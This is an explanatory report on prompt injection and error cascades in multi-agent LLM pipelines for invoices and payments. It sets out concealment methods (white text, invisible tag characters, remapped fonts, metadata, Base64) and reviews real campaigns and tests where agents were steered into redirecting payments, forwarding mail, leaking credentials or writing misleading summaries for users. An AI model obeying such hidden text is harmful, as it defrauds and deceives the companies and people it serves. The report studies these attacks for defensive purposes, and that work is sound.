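# Security and resilience of multi-agent LLM document pipelines: prompt injection and error cascades

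## What is a multi-agent document pipeline, and what can go wrong in it?

A multi-agent document pipeline is a chain of AI programs that processes business documents, such as invoices or insurance claims, with little human work in between. Each program, called an agent, is a language model with a role, instructions and software tools, and its output can trigger actions. For example, one agent opens the incoming mail, another copies the figures from the attachment, and the last pays the bill. Besides ordinary software failures, these pipelines have two weaknesses that come from their language models. An outsider can put instructions in a document, which a model may then follow as if the company had written them. A model can also make an ordinary mistake that later agents accept and build on.

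### One invoice, five agents

For example, a manufacturer might receive a €12,480 invoice by email from a longtime supplier. Five agents handle it in turn.

| Agent | Reads | Writes | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | The email and its attachment | Document type, sender, likely supplier, location of the file | Mailbox, file store |
| Extraction | The attached PDF | Supplier name, invoice and order numbers, amount, due date, bank account | PDF reader, text recognition |
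| Matching | The extracted fields, the purchase order, the record of goods received | "Match", or a list of differences | Read access to the purchasing and warehouse systems |
| Approval | The extracted fields, the match result, the company's spending rules | Approve, hold, or pass to a person | Invoice status in the accounting system, internal messages |
| Payment | The approved record | A payment order | The bank's payment interface |

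The matching agent performs a three-way match, comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. Neither of those contains the supplier's bank account, so the match can't verify where the money will go. The company has the right account stored in its supplier record. But because suppliers sometimes change banks, whoever built this chain chose to use the account number from the newest document. The payment agent takes that number from the extracted fields and never opens the supplier record.

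A handoff is the message, record or summary that one agent passes to another. Real handoffs are mostly files with named fields. In the nine-stage invoice system of *Agent Gym* (2026), every stage writes a numbered file, from the classification of the document to the audit log. A single agent with 18 tools runs all nine stages, so a pipeline with many stages doesn't necessarily use many models. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (Kulkarni and Kulkarni, 2026) includes a sequential chain in which each agent receives everything the earlier agents wrote and adds to it. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a system in commercial use whose extraction stage attaches a confidence score to each field. Documents with low scores go to a person. That system's work ends once the data is clean. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using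 LLMs* (2026) also covers the payment, with agents that pass control to each other through structured handoffs.

The manufacturer's five agents always run in the same order, so a simple program can pass the record from one to the next. Larger systems use an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to the other agents and combines their results. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes tests of two designs at the software company SAP, on simulated businesses with up to 200 mock agents. In one design, a planning model reads short summaries of all the agents, loads the full descriptions of those it selects, and builds a graph of the dependencies between calls. Before each call, a small model writes the next agent's prompt from the task and the earlier results. After each answer, a model decides whether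 to continue, retry or change the plan. Text from an invoice can therefore reach an agent that never opened the invoice, and a model may have reworded it on the way.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for systems that decide their own next step, and would call a chain with a fixed order a workflow. They add that workflows also suffer from cascading errors, so the stricter usage changes little here.

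### Why companies split the work

Some of the reasons are organisational. Reid and colleagues point out that different departments automate their own work at different times, then find that their agents depend on each other. For example, an HR agent that processes a new hire has to reach the IT agent that sets up accounts and the finance agent that runs payroll.

The technical case for a pipeline is that a single prompt does badly on a hard document. Kulkarni and Kulkarni list the problems: a long filing exceeds what the model can take in at once, cutting it into pieces severs its cross-references, invented values become more common as the task grows, and nothing checks the result. They studied American company filings, including annual reports that averaged 142 pages. Length is hardly a problem for a one-page invoice. Gosmar and Zenezini provide better evidence for invoices and similar documents.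 A model given 100 documents directly got 60% of them entirely right. Adding the other stages raised the figure to 92.5%, and human review raised it to 98.5%. The largest gain came from a stage that converts the page into clean text using a document-parsing library and no large language model. Their result therefore supports dividing the work into stages more than it supports using many language models.

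Splitting the work among agents also lets a company give each agent different permissions. In the example, only the payment agent can reach the bank, and it never opens an email. This separation gives little protection as long as the payment agent pays whatever account the record contains. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out paying suppliers.

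### Instructions and data in one stream

The extraction agent's software joins the company's instructions ("find the following fields") to the text of the invoice and sends the result to the model. The model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process ensures that the model treats the company's instructions as commands and the invoice as data.

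Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the program pastes it into a query and runs it. Parameterised queries largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine never executes the data. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent solution, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can make attacks harder by putting markers around document text and training models to give real instructions priority. But David C argues that these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, and that prompt injection may never be largely eliminated as SQL injection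 was. This judgement is based on how current models work, and a different architecture could change it.

### Two bad days

In the first failure, an attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and sends the invoice from there. Besides the usual items, the PDF contains instructions for any software that reads it to record a new bank account and note that the supplier has confirmed the change. The instructions may be in a form that no human reader would notice. The extraction agent's model follows them. The matching agent finds that the goods and amount agree, the approval agent sees a match and a confirmed account, and the payment agent sends €12,480 to the attacker.

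This chain would also have paid the fraudster if the invoice had just had a false account number printed on it, a fraud that long predates language models. The hidden passage can, in addition, produce the false confirmation or steer an agent away from a check that would have caught the new number, so it matters more in companies that have such checks.

This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which a line inside a passage for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the term, by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Within days, people were doing it for fun to a recruitment company's Twitter bot. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. Greshake, Endres and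 colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In this form, the attacker plants the text in content that an application will later process, and needs no access to the application. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and on their own test applications, and named email as one way to deliver it. The invoice is a case of the indirect form, because the attacker only sent the manufacturer a document.

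The second failure involves no attacker. The supplier's invoice arrives as a poor scan, and the extraction agent misreads a 3 in the bank account number as an 8. The record it writes has every field filled in, in the right format. Matching and approval go through as before, and the payment agent issues an order for €12,480 to the wrong account.

An error cascade is a failure of this kind, in which later agents accept one agent's mistake and build on it. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with an invented factory, where a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K" and a procurement agent then places rush orders for ten times the material. They argue that a human colleague might well have questioned the figure, while a language-model agent typically takes it as a premise. The example does not measure how often cascades happen. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of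 Rivals* (2026) reports a smaller but real case, from a test in which several agents reconciled nine supplier invoices with a company's books. A reviewing step caught three extraction errors that would otherwise have produced "structurally valid but semantically incorrect output", meaning tables that had all the proper columns but were missing values in important places, an error that is easier to spot than a wrong digit.

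### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for these problems long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three that everyday speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

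In the poor scan example, the fault is the smudged digit together with the model's weakness at reading such digits. The error is the 8 in the record, and the failure is a payment that does not reach the supplier. In the attack example, the fault is the planted passage. Avižienis and colleagues use "attack" for a malicious fault that comes from outside the system. Outside faults, they write, usually need a vulnerability, which is a fault already inside the system that lets the outside fault do damage. Here the vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input.

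Their description of how errors spread fits a pipeline closely. When an error reaches the output of component A, A has failed, and its failure is a new external fault for component B, which depends on A. The extraction agent has therefore already failed when it writes the wrong account number, although the company has not yet lost any money. The error is latent until something detects it. It may never matter, because a system can contain a wrong value that it never uses. If the payment agent took the account number from the supplier record, the wrong number in the extracted fields would do no harm on either bad day, provided that no agent had already copied it into the supplier record.

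### Where trust begins and ends

Both failures depend on later agents trusting the handoff. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and measure A's trust in B by how far A lacks any means of tolerating B's failures. By that measure, the payment agent trusts the extraction agent completely. Each step also makes the record look more reliable than it is. The label "approved" ends up applying to the whole record, although the agents checked only the goods and the amount, and nobody checked the account.

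The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose procurement agent produces outputs that other agents come to "implicitly trust". An attacker who gains control of one minor tool in that agent's workflow can then approve payments without setting off an alert. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning that a component with high privileges acts for someone who has none. In this example, the attacker reaches the manufacturer's bank through the payment agent. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that ranks software risks, lists insecure communication between agents and cascading failures as separate risks for agent systems.

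Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a separation between areas of a system that have different levels of trust. The system may need to validate or block data that crosses one. Every handoff that carries text from the invoice needs a boundary, though the manufacturer's designers would probably draw only one, at the mailbox, between the outside world and the five agents. The extracted fields are still untrusted because an outsider chose their contents, even though the company's own software wrote them into its database. Even the matching agent's verdict is doubtful if its model read free text from the invoice before reaching that verdict. Another boundary belongs around the supplier record, the purchase orders and the goods receipts, which no agent that reads incoming mail should be able to change. The last one belongs between the payment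 agent and the bank, where a database entry becomes a payment.

The bad scan and the attack cross the same boundaries, but a check that catches mistakes at one of them may not stop an attacker. Euro account numbers contain two check digits, and a program that recomputes them will catch any single misread digit. The manufacturer never runs this check, but its bank will, so the bad scan will probably lead to a rejected transfer and a delayed payment to the supplier. The attacker's number passes the check because it belongs to a real account.

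The manufacturer can also estimate how often the chain makes mistakes by running a thousand old invoices through it and counting the wrong account numbers. It can expect a similar share next month, as long as the invoices stay similar. Many misreadings will be in fields where they do little harm, but an attacker targets the bank account every time and can change the wording after each failed attempt. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so the company can watch for signs such as a run of failed tool calls. Because attackers can adapt, a filter's score against a fixed collection of old attacks can overstate how well it works. An adaptive attack, which someone revises against the company's particular defence, is a harder test.

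## How can an invoice carry instructions to a model, and has it happened?

An invoice file contains commands for drawing the page, along with fonts, images and descriptive fields, and software that reads the file can pass a model text that never appears on screen. An attacker can use this hidden text to give instructions to the extraction agent without alarming the accounts department. Criminals have been sending emails with text hidden this way since at least the summer of 2025, some of them posing as invoices. Public accounts describe attempts, but none confirms that a company lost money because a model followed instructions in an invoice.

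### The page and the text layer

A PDF normally stores a page of text as a series of drawing commands that set the font, size and colour, move to a point on the page and draw characters there. A viewer carries out these commands to produce the rendered page. The characters in the commands make up the text layer, which lets someone search the PDF or copy a sentence out of it. The format does not require the text layer to match the rendered page. Scanning software makes legitimate use of this by laying invisible text over the picture of a page so that the scan can be searched.

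The manufacturer's extraction agent could read the €12,480 invoice in three ways. Text extraction takes the characters straight from the text layer, which is fast and cheap and ignores how the page looks. Optical character recognition (OCR) works on an image of the page and identifies letters by their shapes. Direct image reading gives that image to a model that can interpret pictures as well as text. Many systems combine these routes, for example by extracting text where a page has a text layer and using OCR only where it has none. Some services that accept PDFs give the model both the extracted text and an image of each page. Each kind of concealment works on some routes and fails on others:

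| What the attacker uses | Text extraction | OCR of the rendered page | Direct image reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White, tiny or covered text | Exposes the model | Usually does not | Usually does not |
| Characters that do not display | Exposes the model unless software removes them | Does not | Does not |
| A font that remaps letters | Returns the false text | Returns what a person sees | Returns what a person sees |
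| Metadata and comments | Only if the software passes them on | Does not | Does not |
| Text inside an image | Does not | Exposes the model | Exposes the model |

The pipeline's builder largely determines this by choosing a parser, and can easily overlook that the choice affects security as well as accuracy.

### Where the text can hide

White text on a white background is the oldest of these tricks. Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that website owners used it 25 years ago to influence search engines, and it has now appeared in a US court filing. Tiny text and text behind a picture have much the same effect. A text extractor will usually return all of it, because colour, size and position do not change the characters in the drawing commands. OCR works from the rendered page, where white text on white is invisible. It may still detect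 very pale or very small lettering that a person overlooks if the software enlarges the page or raises its contrast.

Some characters are invisible on screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains a block of "tag" characters that duplicates the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. Its designers meant them to mark the language of a text, and most fonts draw nothing for them. A reader therefore can't see a sentence written in tag characters, but a language model may be able to read it. Robust Intelligence (2024) credits Riley Goodside, who also publicised the GPT-3 attacks of 2022, with showing in January 2024 that such text can carry a prompt injection. Zero-width characters serve similar purposes. Invisible characters are also used in attacks that don't involve AI. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack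 techniques, covers their use to hide malicious code from human reviewers and simple scanners.

A PDF can also embed its own fonts. Each font contains the shapes to draw and a table that links those shapes to characters. An attacker who edits the table can make the page display one string while the text layer holds another. On the manufacturer's invoice, the page could show the supplier's real account number while text extraction returns the attacker's. A clerk who compared the page on screen with the supplier record would find a match. OCR and image reading would recover the real number, because they work from the shapes. The attack doesn't require the model to follow any instructions, because the model only has to copy the text it receives.

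Files also have descriptive fields, such as title, author and keywords. Some document loaders attach the title and author to the text they give the model, so an attacker can put instructions in fields that people rarely check. The formatted body of an email can also contain comments that mail programs never display. These reach the model if a tool passes on the email's raw code, but not if it extracts only the displayed text. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) notes that whether hidden content reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the email. Specialists interviewed by ITWeb add that an attacker can spread instructions over several messages, which a model that remembers earlier messages might then combine.

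Text extractors miss text inside an image, such as a logo, a stamp or a scanned page, but OCR and image-reading models can read it. People may overlook it if the lettering is pale or part of a busy background. One of ITWeb's interviewees also warns that attackers could embed a payload in the pixels of an email signature, but doesn't report an actual attack. The manufacturer could remove most of the difference between what people and models read by ignoring the text layer and reading only rendered pages, but it would misread more digits. It would also still be exposed to instructions inside images and in ordinary small print that people could read but don't.

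### What MalDoc tested

In *MALDOC*, Shekhar, Bordoloi and colleagues describe a system that automatically attacks document-processing agents. It first reads a PDF in all three ways. A planning model then picks out the fields that matter most to the agent's decision, and another step plans where to add, replace or delete text. A program makes these changes with hidden text, remapped fonts or visual overlays (extra elements placed on top of the page). Finally, a simulated agent processes both the clean and the altered document, and the system compares what the agent recorded and which tools it called. The procedure takes about four and a half minutes and costs around $0.15 per document.

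The researchers kept only alterations that left the rendered page unchanged by a standard measure of image similarity. They also showed people 30 pairs of clean and altered pages, and in 97% of the pairs the majority saw no difference. The documents came from a public collection of PDFs created on computers, with no scans. The six simulated agents were for fields such as finance, insurance and healthcare. They had ten tools between them and ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Grok.

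The attacks succeeded in 86% of runs, but success was defined broadly. An attack counted if the agent recorded a different value, made a different tool call, did its task worse, or used more tokens than it had on the clean document. Attack success rates normally count only attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and a fraudster gains nothing from making the agent use more tokens. The 86% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often someone could redirect a payment.

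The narrower measures are more informative. Between 5% and 9% of runs on clean documents had a wrong tool call or a changed field, depending on the model and technique, compared with 81% to 94% on altered documents. Random variation between runs explains very little of this difference. All three techniques worked about equally well. When the researchers replaced the planning model with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral-Large, the overall success rate stayed between 74% and 95%, so an attacker wouldn't need the best available model to plan the alterations.

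Other figures in the paper are harder to reconcile. The abstract gives 72% as the rate of task degradation, but the body gives it as a share of successful attacks, which would be about 62% of all runs. The results also list question-answering scores of 79 to 97 on clean documents and 6 to 11 on altered ones. But by the paper's breakdown, only 55% of successful attacks, or a little under half of all runs, affected the answers to questions, which is too few to lower the average that much. The low scores may be the number of points lost rather than the scores that remained.

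Regardless of those numbers, the models must have received the text layer through the file-upload services the researchers used. The altered pages looked the same as the originals, so a model that received only page images should have behaved as before, but behaviour changed in most runs. A company that uploads invoices to such a service may not know whether the service gives the model page images, the text layer or both.

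The experiment does not separate obedience from misreading, because its totals count alterations that add text together with those that replace a value. The difference matters for newer models, which may refuse an instruction more often than GPT-4o did, because a falsified account number contains no instruction to refuse. Shekhar and colleagues also tested detection. PhantomLint, a program built to find hidden text in documents, flagged 28% of the files with hidden text, 15% of those with overlays and 10% of those with remapped fonts. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet caught between 9% and 27%, depending on the technique.

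### A false account number in plain sight

In the older fraud, the attacker prints a false account number in plain view on the invoice, so the text layer, the rendered page and the clerk's reading all agree. Removing hidden text or training the model to ignore instructions doesn't help, because the invoice contains neither hidden text nor instructions. The extraction agent is working correctly when it records the attacker's account number. Detecting the fraud requires comparing the invoice with something outside it, such as the supplier record.

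This kind of fraud is far more common than prompt injection, to judge by the volumes that security companies report. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executive of the recipient's company and told the accounts payable department to pay nearly $50,000. Each email included a fabricated invoice and a forwarded conversation between the supposed chief executive and the software company ServiceNow. According to Smalley (2026) in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, researchers found the campaign in early August, and about 88% of the targets were American. Microsoft saw signs that the attackers had used AI to write the templates. The emails were meant to deceive people, but an approval agent that read the forwarded conversation could also take it as evidence that the invoice was genuine.

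An attacker can also combine the two methods effectively. Even if software strips the hidden passage with the supplier's supposed confirmation from the manufacturer's invoice, the extraction agent still records the new, false account number when it is also printed on the page.

### Hidden text for security scanners

Most of the injections that criminals have sent were aimed at security software rather than office agents. Companies increasingly use language models to decide whether an incoming email is dangerous, and these models are as vulnerable to instructions in the email as any other model that reads it.

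An email of 6 September 2025 posed as an invoice notice from Booking.com. In SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the security company StrongestLayer describes a large block of text in the email that was hidden from human readers. It contained irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse automated language detection, and instructions to classify the email as a harmless notice from a business partner. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw, which Microsoft had patched in 2022, to run the attacker's code. That code downloaded a file with similar hidden text, aimed at any AI tool that might inspect it. This was a real attempt to install malware, and the hidden text had nothing to do with payments. But scanners often screen mailboxes like the one the intake agent reads, so a wrong verdict would let the message into the chain.

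Hidden text can sway a scanner without giving it any instruction. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, found attackers pasting in copy from newsletters that had previously passed spam filters, in the hope that the mixture would look harmless. A researcher interviewed by IT Brew had counted a few dozen distinct cases in one week of phishing emails containing unrelated text in a tiny font, including text about sportswear and a love story. "We did not see it work," the researcher said. These too were attempts, and they are closer to the old practice of padding spam with innocent words than to prompt injection.

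Scholten and Filar (June 2026) of Sublime Security wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections they had seen in real email were meant to make security tools judge the email harmless. They also described a password-stealing email campaign that used a more elaborate injection. The injected text imitated web browser data and was written in the first person, as if the AI were already thinking aloud. It included a claim that the AI ignores embedded instructions, apparently so that the model would adopt the rest of the text as its own thoughts. Sublime's product flagged these emails as malicious.

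Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for an email that tries to make an agent take an action and "indirect" for one that tries to change a scanner's verdict. In the more common usage, which follows Greshake and colleagues, both are indirect.

### Invisible characters without a message

A campaign that Microsoft tracked in 2026 used tag characters and looked at first like very large-scale prompt injection. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) describe it in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*. Their team wrote a search for emails containing tag characters, expecting to find hidden instructions. The first version kept matching harmless messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which legitimately contain these characters. After the team excluded these emojis, few matches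 remained, and most of those were harmless.

The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily totals later reached 2.37 million, fell almost to nothing at weekends, and dropped sharply after 15 May. About 96% of the volume came from senders whose names suggested business loans and credit. The team found no instructions to an AI in the sample of messages it opened.

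The attackers had used the characters for the opposite purpose, to hide text from software while keeping it readable for people. In a prompt injection, tag characters spell out a message that software can read but a person cannot see. In these emails, the attackers put a single invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding". The recipient still saw the whole word, but a filter searching for "funding" found two fragments. A machine-learning classifier might also have missed the word, because the extra character changes how the software divides the text into tokens.

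These were real phishing attempts that targeted people and didn't try to instruct a model, so a count of emails with invisible characters is a poor measure of prompt injection. The characters probably didn't help the attackers much, at least against Microsoft's customers, because other signals, such as the sender's reputation, were enough to flag over 99% of the messages. Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before any software evaluates an email, which prevents their use in both phishing and prompt injection. Its filters can also run OCR on an image of the message, so that they evaluate the same text the recipient sees.

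### Assistants that mislead the people they serve

An assistant that only summarises email cannot pay anyone, but its summary can persuade an employee to do so. Barracuda, another email security company, had reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025), and in October 2026 it published a closer look at emails written for both a person and an assistant. Mascellino (2026) summarises the findings in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. One sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It gave the human reader a password-protected attachment, which many scanners cannot inspect, and included the password in the message. It also contained hidden instructions that could make an assistant's summary describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so that someone who had ignored it might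 go back and open it.

In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden block instructing the summarising AI to add a false priority task telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who acted on the task would send the next payment to the attacker. Arntz describes this as an attempt to turn a fraudulent request into the assistant's recommendation. People who have learned to distrust unexpected emails may be less wary of their own software. The same thing could happen to the manufacturer if its approval agent sent a person a doubtful invoice with a summary that the invoice had influenced.

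The attackers most often hid the text in comments in the email's code, in invisible styling, in zero-width characters or in Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. Base64 text can be left visible because a person sees gibberish and a filter finds no suspicious words, while a capable model may decode it. Barracuda presents the invoice email as a real example, so it counts as an attempt. The company did not say how widespread the two-target campaign was, and neither Mascellino nor Arntz names a business that changed a supplier's details because of such an email.

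In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test at the Dutch bank Bunq in which the injection did not need to be hidden. Their security company, Blue41, sent a customer account €0.02 and put the injection in the transfer's description field, where people normally write what a payment is for. Nothing happened until the customer asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions. The assistant's software then fetched the records, including the description, and the model followed the text in it. The customer saw a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The message could mention real transactions because it came from the assistant inside the bank's own app.

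This was a controlled demonstration, and Bunq has since fixed the weakness. The bank's existing filters missed the text because it resembled an ordinary payment description. The text became dangerous only when the assistant's software passed it to a model with the rest of the input. Invoices have similar fields, such as the payment reference and the remarks line. An extraction agent routinely copies these fields into the record, and because their text is visible, a parser that strips hidden text would not remove it.

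### An invoice addressed to an agent

If an assistant has tools, the attacker may not need to persuade anyone. Notebookcheck reported that Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity demonstrated this in August 2025 with AgentFlayer, an attack that hid white text in a document. When a user gave the document to an AI system, the model dropped the user's task and searched the connected cloud storage for passwords and other access credentials.

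On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud campaign aimed at agents of this kind. The company published its report, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, four days later, and Trent (2026) gives a detailed account in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The visible part of the emails was conventional. They contained invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company, and the sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. The recipient was usually the financial controller, the person responsible for a company's accounts. The emails offered a 10% discount that was about to expire and included made-up replies to suggest that a conversation was already under way.

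The attackers wrote a short instruction in tag characters and hid it in an element of the email's code with white text, a one-pixel font and no height or width. Software that looked for invisible styling could find the element, but would have to decode the characters to read the instruction. A screenshot of the email would show neither the element nor the instruction. Nothing was hidden in the PDF, so in the manufacturer's chain the intake agent would have encountered the instruction in the email, but an extraction agent that opened only the attachment would not have.

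The instruction was to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to an address that appeared to belong to accounts payable. It included no request for a payment or confidential data. An email agent might routinely forward invoices to the people who pay them, so a rule against unusual actions might not have stopped it. If the agent worked in the financial controller's mailbox, the forwarded message would have come from the controller. Accounts payable would then have received a stranger's email as an internal request, possibly in a mailbox where another agent was waiting to process it.

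It is less clear whether the message would have arrived. The address contained a plus sign, and many mail systems ignore the text between the plus sign and the @. On those systems, delivery depends on a mailbox with the name before the plus sign, and it is uncertain why the attackers expected their targets to have one. Trent believes they researched the companies beforehand and adapted the address to each recipient.

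Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary of the email, and some identified an injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not list forwarding among the outcomes or specify whether the models had a tool for forwarding mail. A model that mentioned the instruction in a summary evidently received it, but that doesn't establish what the same model would do with access to a mailbox. When a model didn't mention the text, the software may have removed the characters, or the model may have received them and left them out of its response.

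The campaign was a real attempt, and Sublime's software detected it. It is the clearest public example of criminals combining a fraudulent invoice with an instruction to an agent that can take actions. In June, Scholten and Filar were still seeing almost only attempts to mislead scanners. Trent describes the technique as experimental and expects it to spread as companies let more agents act on their mail.

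Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. They have a commercial reason to publicise them, and they see only the attacks their own products catch. The lack of a confirmed loss is also weaker evidence than it seems. A company that discovers it has paid a false invoice may never learn whether an agent or a person was deceived unless someone inspects the code of the original email.

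The only public claim of actual losses involves websites. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, reports that attackers hid instructions on malicious sites, leading agents to make unauthorised payments that caused financial losses. It refers to two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so the claim of losses needs confirmation from Zscaler's own findings.

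## How well do current models and filters resist instructions hidden in documents?

The leading models now ignore most instructions hidden in documents. In published tests, attacks on them still succeed between about 0.4% and 10% of the time, depending on the model and the attack. Filters that clean or screen a document before the model reads it stop the cruder attacks, but people who study a particular filter can usually get past it. A company can add either defence without rebuilding its pipeline. However, both mainly target instructions and do little against believable false statements in a document.

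### Training the model

Training models on examples of prompt injection makes them more resistant to it. In a typical example, the user asks for a summary of a document, the document contains an instruction to do something else, and the model is rewarded for writing the summary anyway. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes an influential version of this training. The software labels each part of the input by its origin, and the model learns to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and text from documents and tools lowest.

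Real invoices make this harder because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as to pay within 30 days or to quote a reference number. The extraction agent has to record these without carrying them out. Training gives its model a strong tendency to do this, but unfamiliar wording can make it fail. A model that has learned to disregard commands in documents may also still accept false statements in them. An attacker could therefore use the hidden passage in the manufacturer's invoice to state that the supplier has changed banks and that someone has confirmed the new account.

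### Filtering the document first

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats model training and safeguards that run while the model is in use as separate kinds of protection. A company can also add its own filters, the simplest of which deletes invisible characters. An ordinary program can delete every character on its list with complete reliability. The main side effect is damage to some legitimate text, since Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters for correct spelling. This filter does not remove instructions written in ordinary letters.

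Another method marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell where it begins and ends. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested several ways of doing this: putting delimiters around the document, replacing every space in it with an unusual symbol, and encoding the whole text. They reported that attack success fell from over 50% to below 2%. But the method fails if the model ignores the marks, and an attacker who learns which delimiter a company uses can imitate it.

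A classifier is usually a smaller model that reads the text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. The system then blocks or cleans any text that scores above a threshold. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) describes a system of this kind for text and images. One program scores each piece of text and removes or rewrites what looks like an attempt to override instructions. Another runs text recognition on images, reads their metadata and blurs suspicious areas. A further check examines the main model's output before anything else uses it. The system detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for a filter that searches for suspicious phrases.

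Syed and colleagues list "provable safety" among the system's properties, which is hard to reconcile with the 6% of attacks it missed in their own test. Part of the design also reduces the main model's attention to text with a low trust score. A company can do that with a model it runs itself, but not with one it rents through an ordinary commercial interface, and one of the paper's two model options is rented this way.

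False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose the manufacturer receives 1,000 invoices a month, one of which contains an injection, and its classifier wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to check about 20 harmless invoices for each malicious one, and might soon release flagged invoices without much thought. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce this work but let more attacks through.

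Attackers can also write text that a classifier has no reason to flag, as Blue41 did with the payment description at Bunq. Aim Security did the same with EchoLeak, a vulnerability it discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. It got past Microsoft's injection classifier by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak as a way to extract data without any action by the user.

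### How researchers test resistance

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) established the usual design for these tests. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the benchmark plants an instruction in that file to send money to someone else. A program then inspects the simulated bank to see which payments the agent made. The benchmark reports how often the attack achieved its goal and how often the agent still completed the user's task. The second figure is needed because an agent that refused to read bills would resist the attack but fail the user's task.

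A defence can score very well on such a benchmark if the attacks stay the same, because its developers know roughly what the attacks look like and may adjust the defence until it catches them. In *Indirect Prompt Injections: Are Firewalls All You Need, or Stronger Benchmarks?* (2025), Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed two simple filters between an agent and its tools, one to remove unnecessary information from what the agent sends and one to clean what comes back. Attack success dropped to zero or close to it on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo. They traced these results to programming errors, flawed measures of success and, above all, weak attacks. When they used stronger attacks, they got through their own filters.

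The best evidence on adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. People also attacked the defences in a competition with prize money. More than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences, including specially trained models, classifiers and the marking method that Hines and colleagues had tested.

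The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* could try many times and see how close they had come. A criminal who sends invoices to the manufacturer learns much less, usually only whether the money arrives. But if the manufacturer uses a popular commercial model and a standard filter, the criminal can rent the same ones and practise on them first. The paper's results therefore probably overstate the danger from an opportunist and give a fair idea of what a patient attacker could do.

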